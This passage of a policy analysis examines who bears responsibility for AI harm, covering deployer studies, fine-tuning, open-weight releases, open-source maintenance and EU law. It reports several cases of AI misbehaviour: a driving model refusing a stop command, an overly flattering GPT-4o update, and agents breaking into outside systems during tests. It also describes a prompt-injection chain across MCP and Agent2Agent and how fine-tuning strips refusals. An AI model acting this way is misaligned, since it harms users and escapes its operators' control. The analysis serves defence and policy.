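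His most distinctive concern is what happens when developers combine MCP with other protocols. One is Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation two months later. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, whereas Agent2Agent lets agents pass tasks to one another over a network. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how callers must prove their identity. The dispute over local commands does not arise, because the other agent is already running and the caller does not have to start it. But an agent that proves its identity can still send an illegitimate request.

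A hidden instruction in a hospital letter could take control of a clinic's summariser. The summariser could then use MCP to retrieve a patient's record and Agent2Agent to ask a billing agent to send it elsewhere. The billing agent might correctly identify the summariser and comply because it trusts that system. Syed calls this movement between systems "protocol pivoting" and warns that safeguards designed for each protocol separately do not address it. The integrator who joined the two protocols is better placed than either protocol's maintainers to notice the combined risk, but may lack the staff and expertise to test for it.

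## What deployers can and cannot do to make AI systems safe

Leaving safety to integrators and deployers works only if they know how their AI systems fail and have the staff and money to act on that knowledge. Studies since 2024 suggest that most know about the risks but far fewer act on them consistently.

### Developers who build on other people's models

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on ready-made models. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by type of failure. The database is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

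Awareness of the risks was high in the survey, where 97% rated problems in the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important and 87% said the same of unreliable output. Safety practice was weakest when teams chose a model at the start of a project. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, but only five described looking into a model's known weaknesses. Half of the interviewees relied partly on a supplier's reputation, and one said of choosing Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

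The quality of testing also varied. Some interviewees asked the model a few random questions and read the answers, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. Survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important concern, yet it featured in 31% of the incidents. In a typical case, an employer let software decide whom to dismiss.

In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed that vague or missing guidelines held them back. One interviewee had to avoid any "untrusted third-party library" but had no clear definition of "untrusted". Respondents also reported shortages of staff (83%) and of money or time (74%). Poor documentation was reported as often as the staff shortage, and only the people who made the models and datasets can do much to fix it. However, the survey gave respondents a list of possible difficulties, and at least 64% agreed with each one. The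 79% figure therefore shows that unclear guidelines are a common complaint, but not that they are the main obstacle.

An employer's rules made a difference too. One interviewee had to encrypt datasets before moving them, while another's team had only agreed verbally not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Gao and colleagues describe the first organisation as a large company and the second as a small team, but their participant table lists both as small.

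The study has clear limits. The researchers contacted 667 people through the model-hosting site Hugging Face, starting with larger organisations, and interviewed 13 of them. They found another five through their own contacts, but two of the 18 interviews were unusable. The survey used a paid online panel, and all participants described their own habits. Only about one in ten worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage, so the results may not apply to hospitals, where rules are usually stricter.

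### Security staff and their own advice

Some safeguards are missing for reasons other than ignorance. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations. The interviewees work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, so they are unusually expert deployers.

Nearly all of them suggested retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents, as a remedy for invented answers, but only one reported using it. Some proposed fine-tuning, but none had done it. Almost all said that running a model on their own machines would prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet 19 used commercial cloud services at work. Using the cloud can be compatible with protecting sensitive data, because a team can summarise public reports there while keeping customers' data out of it.

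Most interviewees wanted a person to check the model's output, but they also rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the researchers presented. One manager described how staff skip a review because the tool is usually right, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check. Some thought only experts could reliably spot mistakes, which is a problem if, as others thought, the tool helps junior staff most.

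The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some teams may have since adopted what they recommended. Even so, the study is good evidence of a large gap between knowing about a safeguard and having it in place. Several participants said competition left them little choice but to adopt AI anyway.

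In other professions the work can fall on individual employees. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in 2024, in fields including law and healthcare. The interviewees deleted names and details by hand before giving text to a model, then treated every answer as an unchecked draft. One analyst complained that this was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload". A company lawyer said their employer had no formal AI policy. The sample was small, but a clinician who has to check every summary would recognise the complaint.

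### Skills and preparation by size of firm

Interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and official statistics help only a little. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from an international small-business association, reports that AI use among small firms in OECD countries rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, when it reached 29.5% among medium-sized firms and 52.1% among large ones. Small firms greatly outnumber large ones, so most businesses that use AI are probably still small.

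Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 70.3% of EU firms that had considered AI in 2025 but did not use it cited a lack of expertise, and 53.6% cited legal uncertainty, according to AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. AI World puts the share citing expertise at 70.9% for small firms. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a similar result among euro-area firms that use AI little or not at all. Staying away from AI is a reasonable decision for a firm that lacks the skills. The greater worry is firms that use AI without them, which these figures do not count.

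In late 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. *Generative AI and the SME workforce* reports that a third or fewer of those using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or researching legal questions. The survey measured general preparation rather than risk assessment, and it can't show whether large firms do better because it didn't include them. A shop that uses AI to draft advertisements may also not need much preparation.

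Many small firms have little control over the AI they use. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), which reports on an OECD survey, found that most use off-the-shelf products. Buyers of these products can change only what the settings allow. According to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*, 61% of the 2,018 firms surveyed used AI and 76% were at an early stage. The OECD found its respondents through online platforms, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

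### How fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals

An integrator who fine-tunes a model can damage a safeguard without noticing. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as hospital records paired with good summaries. The model's maker also used training to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and both rounds adjust the same parameters, so changes that improve the summaries may weaken the refusals. After testing the summaries and finding them better, the integrator has no obvious reason to test anything else.

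Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how fine-tuning affects safety at the National Research Council Canada. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, leaving out anything about safety. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests than the original model did.

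The results also varied by chance. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through one dataset, Meta's model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A firm that tests its model once could easily get an unusually good result.

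Meta's model lost much less when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the new content, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the loss.

By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had built protections into the service, and the service's log listed a safety evaluation. Earlier research had found that harmless fine-tuning made OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, so the company may have fixed the problem for all its customers at once. Each run cost less than $40, which a two-person integrator can afford, but such a firm is much less likely to have someone who knows that refusals need retesting.

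Published fine-tuned models look less alarming on average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public models with the official versions designed to follow instructions. The public models' safety scores were about 4.9 percentage points lower on average across eight models in Meta's Llama family, and no lower on average across four in Alibaba's Qwen family. The Llama group includes Meta's own model from before it was trained to follow instructions, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points.

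Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Qwen model, Sushi-Coder, lost 13 points. Another gained 18, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30, so it may have become safer partly by refusing too much. The models' public descriptions were a poor guide to how they had changed. The sample also included models that people had deliberately made less safe, so the audit does not measure accidental damage alone.

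The studies show that harmless fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals but often does not, so an integrator has to test to find out. Both results come from small models. Weakened refusals matter more in a public chatbot, which will receive harmful requests, than in the clinic's summariser, which only clinicians use. Neither study measured whether fine-tuning makes a model leave allergies out of a summary.

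Han and Takahashi also built a small patch that a supplier could extract once from an original model and share with everyone who had adapted that model. The patch raised safety scores in the Llama family by about 8.5 points with little effect on other abilities, but it had larger side effects in the Qwen family. They warn that people could misuse such a patch. Still, an integrator can load a ready-made patch much more easily than work out how to repair a model.

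### Models left open to the internet

Running an open-weight model on one's own machine keeps data in-house, but the owner then has to secure the machine. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts connections only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting, and it does not require a password. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama machines open to the public internet, in 130 countries. Nearly half offered models that could call tools. Strangers could run requests on such a machine at the owner's expense, and might also gain access to anything valuable its tools were connected to.

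The companies scanned for 293 days, and home connections often change address, so fewer machines were probably open at any one time. Many may also have belonged to hobbyists rather than businesses. But the case shows a weakness in relying on safe defaults. Ollama's default was safe, but owners who wanted to use the model from a second device had a reason to change that setting. Requiring a password at that point would have protected people who didn't realise they were letting in everyone else.

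### What only a deployer can do

Some safeguards depend on facts that a model's maker does not have. For example, a clinic that uses a model to summarise patients' records knows that the tool must read the records and never needs to send them anywhere. The integrator can therefore give the tool a read-only account and no access to email, and nobody at the clinic needs to understand the model. A hidden instruction in a hospital letter then cannot make the tool email a record to a stranger, even if the instruction takes over the model completely.

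Deployers also decide how human review works. A clinician will not reread two years of notes to check a summary, but can take a few seconds to compare the allergies it lists with those in the record. Some of the security teams wanted two people to approve a new response plan before anyone used it. Both checks give the reviewer something specific to look at, which makes them harder to skip than a general instruction to be careful.

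Testing a model in the setting where it will be used can reveal problems that would look like virtues elsewhere. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study by the University of York and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) gave four models 30 spoken driving commands in a test system. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer, which is far too slow for steering. The test shows that such failures can happen, but it did not measure how often they would happen on the road. Feakins and colleagues also note that a company deploying a model has little access to its internals and minimal control over its training. The company can choose another model or monitor the one it has, but it usually cannot repair a faulty model.

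Only the deployer sees what happens to its patients or customers afterwards, but rare errors are hard to spot. Suppose the summariser omits an allergy from 1% of summaries. If the clinic checks 50 at random, it has a 60% chance of finding no omissions (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it must check 299, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. A small clinic must check as many summaries as a national hospital group.

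Twenty clinics that pooled their results would each need to check only 15 summaries. An integrator or model maker that collects reports from all its customers can therefore notice a pattern long before any one customer could. Yet in the survey by Gao and colleagues, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice, and 13% never did it.

### What a bought-in filter adds

Deployers can also buy guardrails, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Some use a small classifier to sort text quickly. Others use a second language model to judge the text, which typically takes five to ten times as long, according to Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. Their employer, Enkrypt AI, sells one of the products they compared.

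Kumar and colleagues argue that no filter can let less harm through without blocking more useful text or slowing the system down. This is generally true when a customer makes one filter stricter, but a better filter could let less harm through and also block less useful text. Filters are especially likely to block harmless medical and legal text because it often shares vocabulary with harmful requests.

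Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful. It catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, or about 200. Somebody has to read 218 alerts to find 18 real problems, which takes about 11 hours at three minutes each. The filter itself may cost little. In December 2024 Amazon cut the price of its content filter to 15 cents per 1,000 units of text of up to 1,000 characters each. At that price, checking 10,000 outputs of 3,000 characters would cost $4.50. Most of the expense is staff time, which small firms say they lack.

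A filter that looks for harmful text would pass a patient summary that omits an allergy, because nothing in the remaining text looks harmful. Such a filter is more useful for a public chatbot that people try to provoke.

### A bank, a ministry and a two-person firm

Large organisations are better equipped than small ones to test the AI systems they use. In 2011 American regulators told banks to validate the models they relied on, including those they bought. If a vendor would not reveal how a model worked, the regulators expected the bank to study its results more closely. Large banks therefore had specialists for this work long before they used language models. A ministry can write testing requirements into a contract, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. A two-person firm usually has to accept the supplier's terms and do its testing between other jobs.

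Large deployers do not have every advantage over small ones. A carmaker that needs to change a model somebody else trained is in much the same position as a clinic. Large organisations also have more employees to supervise, so they may find it harder than a two-person firm to keep track of what staff are doing. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 staff told Thurner and colleagues that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

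The case for safety at the point of use is therefore much stronger for a bank than for a clinic, and stronger for permissions than for flaws inside a model. The table below compares the main safeguards with the four capacities needed to bear responsibility. The last column describes the possible loss, because a safeguard can reduce a loss but cannot give a firm the money to pay for it.

| Safeguard | Knowing the risk | Changing the system | Staff and money | Paying if it fails |
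|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the tool's permissions | The deployer knows what the job requires | The deployer or integrator can, if the product has the settings | Cheap enough for most small firms | Tight limits keep the possible loss down |
| Human review | Reviewers know the subject, but may not know how the model fails | The deployer designs it | Expensive if broad, cheap if it targets one known error | One missed error can cost more than a small firm owns |
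| Check samples of finished work | The deployer sees outcomes, but rare errors require large samples | The deployer can stop using the tool, but seldom repair it | As much work for a small firm as for a large one | Finding an error early means fewer people to compensate |
| Bought-in filter | The deployer has to measure errors on its own text | The deployer can often adjust how strict it is | Low fees, but false alarms take staff time | Missed harm may still fall on the deployer |
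| Retest after fine-tuning | Many integrators may not know that refusals can weaken | The integrator can retrain or return to the original | Repeated tests and someone who can interpret them | A small integrator may be unable to pay |
| Secure a self-hosted model | The owner may not realise that strangers can reach it | The owner has full control | A competent administrator | Leaked records can cost far more than the machine |
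| Correct a flaw inside the model | Deployers see the errors; the maker can look for the cause | The maker can, or a skilled integrator if the weights are open | Beyond most deployers | A large maker can usually pay, but its contract may say it need not |

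## Open-weight models and volunteer-run software

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a flaw for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, the correction reaches only the people who choose to download it, so even a rich and skilled upstream developer may have no control over its product. In other software supply chains, banks and governments depend on a handful of upstream volunteers. Both cases make it harder to argue that responsibility should move upstream.

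### What a maker can do before and after release

Before publishing the weights, a maker can:

- **Choose the training data.** It can leave out material that teaches dangerous skills.
- **Test the model.** Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, records a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard than closed ones, because fewer remedies remain after release.
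- **Stage the release.** *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises makers to offer supervised access first, and to hold back the weights until enough time has passed without serious harm.
- **Document the model.** It can describe the intended uses and known weaknesses, and supply filters for integrators to install.

Once a model's weights are released, its maker cannot see who runs it, and cannot withdraw or update every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI products. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3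 million times a month. A maker can take its own files offline and sue people who break its licence, but Partnership on AI notes that such licences are hard to enforce.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that nobody can guarantee downstream developers will install a corrected version of a model. They conclude that makers of the most capable open models should set stricter limits before release than makers of closed ones. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they are proposing limits for their own employer.

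Deployers also benefit when a model's maker loses control of it. A clinic that runs a downloaded model keeps patients' records on its own machines, and no supplier can change the model without warning or take it away. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws that its maker missed or did not disclose.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Makers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this gives little lasting protection against a determined person who has the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model, so makers can only hope to make removing them expensive. They report that people have already published thousands of text models adapted to disable safeguards, in addition to the models that integrators weaken by accident.

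Cost protects the largest models better, because modifying them requires expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a group that has paid to alter a model can share the altered version, so others can use it without paying to modify the model themselves.

Keeping knowledge out of a model tends to work for longer than training the model to withhold it, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about biological threats from the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and trained models from scratch. These models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of further training. They held up better than models with other safeguards in all but one comparison. Harmless fine-tuning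 weakened some of the other safeguards but did not change the effect of removing the text.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as the largest open-weight models of 2026. They could also still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a filter does less to stop a person who already has the right documents or an agent that can search for them.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science from the training data seems to produce a durable safeguard, while removing toxic language or a narrow topic does not. One test of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Makers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts worked and others failed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the extra computing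 need not deter a large maker. The greater drawback may be lost knowledge, because that filter also discarded many harmless documents.

Filtering is hardest when the dangerous skill is closely related to a useful one. Hacking is an example, since a person who can find a flaw in a program can exploit it or repair it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and paid service, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, with much more post-training. Post-training is the later training that improves how a model carries out tasks.

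*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. The company had noticed that this ability rose steadily with more post-training. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version it had trained without the removals. Its test gives a model a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. The programs include Node.js, which runs many websites, and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

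| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot could leave out the training material that gave a model its hacking skill, but no deployer could, because deployers cannot tell which material that was. The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

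The removals also left most of the new ability in place. Without them, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's, and they cancelled 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. General coding practice probably accounts for much of the remainder, because exploiting a program requires understanding it. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, but models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Its figures therefore don't show what a filter applied from the start could achieve, or how much coding ability the model would lose. They also don't show whether the reduction would last if somebody else trained the model further.

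In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been available for at least three months. But the maker of a closed model can watch for attacks and suspend accounts, so the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

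Moonshot's standard also loosens whenever closed models improve. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. With a gap of that size, a maker following Moonshot's rule would delay the spread of a dangerous skill by months.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing models before publishing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and other leading open models did about as well. If every maker compares its release with what is already available, each can truthfully say it adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

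Competition also limits what one careful maker can achieve. A criminal who wants a downloadable model for hacking can choose DeepSeek's, which scored higher than the filtered Kimi. The removals may also have made Kimi less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that is rarely reviewed for security. A rule for all makers of highly capable open models would deal with the competition, but legislators would still have to decide how much defensive ability to give up.

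Moonshot staged the release, but the deadline for releasing the weights came only 12 days after the paid service launched. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that a similar interval in July was long enough for government testers to examine Kimi K3. That is probably too little time to learn how people will misuse a model in practice.

### When the upstream party is unpaid

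The Linux kernel, Node.js and much of the software around AI models are open source. Companies pay many of the kernel's developers, but some components that are nearly as widely used depend on a few people working in their spare time.

Log4j, for example, is a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba reported a flaw to them that let an outsider take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a particular piece of text. The flaw came from a feature a contributor had added in 2013. Attackers were exploiting the flaw widely by mid-December. The volunteers released a fix a little over two weeks after the report, and three more versions by the end of December as people found related problems.

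Users with far more money took much longer to install the fix. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. Many organisations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2024 Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, found that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Maintainers of free software, like makers of open-weight models, can publish a fix but cannot install it for their users.

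An attacker may also take advantage of a volunteer's lack of time. XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, had essentially one maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 he reminded impatient users that it was "an unpaid hobby project". A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had begun to help, and over more than two years he earned enough trust to publish new versions. In early 2024 he hid a back door in two of them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took about half a second too long and discovered the back door in March, before the infected versions had reached most Linux users.

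Collin and the Log4j volunteers knew their code and could change it, but they lacked the staff and money for constant security work. Volunteers like them are often the least-cost avoiders, but the threat of damages would not give them staff or money, and it might lead them to stop volunteering.

The users could pay instead. If 10,000 companies rely on a library that needs $200,000 of security work a year, an equal split would cost each company $20 a year. But a company that pays nothing gets the same safer library, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

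### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with this by placing most duties on whoever sells a product that contains the software.

| Party | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which supplies a digital product commercially | Assess the risks, ship the product secure by default, check its components, provide security updates and report serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
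| Open-source steward, an organisation such as a foundation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and make some reports | None |
| Individual who contributes code to a project that is not their responsibility | None | None |

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component has to tell whoever maintains it and, where appropriate, share any fix it has written. For example, a company that repaired its own copy of Log4j would have to tell the project's maintainers about the flaw. The act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers, but it makes neglecting a shared component more expensive for manufacturers, which may encourage some to contribute.

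The act came into force in December 2024. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning of the problem. Most other duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well this division works.

The exemption for volunteers may help them but disadvantage small businesses. A two-person integrator that sells the clinic's summariser in the EU would count as a manufacturer, unless the tool was classed as a medical device, since those have their own rules. The firm would have to answer for the security of free components it did not write. It would get some relief, such as simpler paperwork and no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but have the same basic duties as a multinational.

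MCP shows how the roles could divide within one project. The Linux Foundation would probably be the steward of the official development kits, and contributors would have no duties. A company that sold a product with the open settings page that OX Security described would have to secure it. Regulators could act against the seller even if the kits' maintainers had declined to change the default.

Williams and colleagues note that the act also covers AI products. It is less clear whether it covers weights that a company publishes without any code, because the act defines software as computer code. The act concerns only cybersecurity, so it would not help a patient whose allergy the summariser had left out.

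### Whether companies could publish weights to avoid duties

An exemption for open releases may tempt a large company to publish its weights and then claim the lighter treatment meant for volunteers. Critics have good reason to worry, because a company can profit from giving a model away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot can keep selling access to Kimi K3 after other companies start to host it. Publishing the weights also spreads the company's influence when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself.

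A blanket exemption would also perversely reduce a company's obligations because it could no longer monitor its model, even though the company had chosen to give up that control. Volunteers have no similar choice about their lack of money.

The usual defence of the exemption is that nobody can comply with a duty to monitor or recall copies on other people's machines. That is a good reason not to impose the duty, but it doesn't excuse a maker from work it could have done before release. Moonshot had the training data, the staff and a test that showed what the removals achieved. A law could require such companies to do this work and publish the results without making them guarantee what strangers do with the weights. Having to give that guarantee was Howard's main objection to safety rules for developers.

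The Cyber Resilience Act partly closes the loophole, because a company that gives software away to earn money from related services can still be a manufacturer. The act also treats software as open source only if everyone may freely use, change and share it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence, so K3 might not qualify even if weights count as software. The EU's AI Act and its new product liability rules also limit their open-source exemptions.

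One possible gap is that a company could give a project to a foundation, which would have only a steward's duties, and still influence the project through its employees. The company would remain responsible for any products it sold that contained the software, but other firms that built on the project would have to secure their products themselves, which would be hardest for small firms.

Removing the exemptions altogether would mainly hurt people who pose little danger. A university laboratory that publishes a small model for translating a rare language has no legal department, and its model could not help anyone attack the Linux kernel. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models at or near the frontier in dangerous capabilities, so that other open models do not face the same burdens. Only organisations with a lot of computing power can train such frontier models, so most developers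 covered by the framework should be able to afford testing before release.

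## Whether neutrality changes who is legally responsible for AI harm

Under the main laws on AI harm, a maker's legal responsibility does not depend on whether it considers its product neutral. Statutes impose duties based on what a company does, such as supplying a model or putting a system into use, and courts consider what it did and what harm it could have foreseen. A maker can still change its legal position through its licence, the uses it forbids and its customer contracts.

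### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and also covers companies outside the EU that supply models or systems in the EU. It calls both model makers and integrators "providers", but gives them different duties.

| Role in the Act | In the clinic's chain | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model maker | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
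| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Model maker, if the model is among the most powerful | Also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Integrator, if the summariser is high-risk | Manage risks, test accuracy, write instructions, design for human oversight, show that the system complies before selling it |
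| Deployer of a high-risk system | Clinic | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months |

Most of the duties for integrators and clinics apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an agent usually counts as an AI system under the Act but is not necessarily high-risk. The clinic's summariser would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed outside certification. If it only helped with paperwork, the integrator and the clinic might have very few duties under the Act.

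The model maker has to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its licence and the longest input it accepts. Knowing the input limit would help an integrator avoid cutting off the part of a patient's record that mentions an old allergy. But the list does not include error rates for particular uses, so a maker could supply every item on it without telling the integrator how often the model leaves out facts from long records.

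A maker that publishes its model's weights under a free licence can skip this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to sign written agreements with their component suppliers about the information and help the providers need, but it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools. This exemption would cover MCP's development kits and most open frameworks. In both cases, the maker has fewer duties because the product is free and open, regardless of what the maker says about its values.

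### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose the clinic uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, so the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the required testing and paperwork. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

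The chatbot's original maker would then have to cooperate with the clinic and share technical information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a declaration has legal effect, but it requires the maker to rule out some uses, which is nearly the opposite of saying that its product is neutral between uses. A cautious sentence in the terms could leave a small clinic with a provider's duties and no right to the maker's help, though the clinic would have been warned.

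Changing the underlying model is much less likely to make someone its provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier generally becomes the provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Even then, the new provider is responsible only for the change. A $40 fine-tuning run by an integrator would fall far below that threshold, although such runs can badly weaken a model's refusals. The guidelines spare small firms obligations they could not meet, but computing power is a poor measure of how much damage a modification does.

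### Enforcement since August 2026

In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For now, the Act places a heavier burden on model makers than on integrators and deployers, so Europe has started with the equivalent of an upstream floor in the backfiring model.

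The Commission has limited staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

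AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the AI Office was looking into both companies, although lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), but its questions do not establish that either company broke the law.

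### A patient's claim under the new product rules

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate injured people, so the revised Product Liability Directive matters more to them. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

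Suppose the clinic is in France and the summariser leaves out an allergy, causing €1 million of harm. If the summariser was defective, the patient can claim from the integrator, which made the finished product. The model is a component, so if a defect in it made the summariser defective, the patient can also claim from the model maker. Each company may then be liable for the full amount, which is called joint and several liability. If the integrator had only €200,000, the patient could recover the other €800,000 from the model maker.

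The model maker could reply that the fault lay in the summariser's design, for example because the integrator had asked only for "active problems". The Directive allows component makers this defence. It also helps patients who cannot see inside the product by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. A court may presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely.

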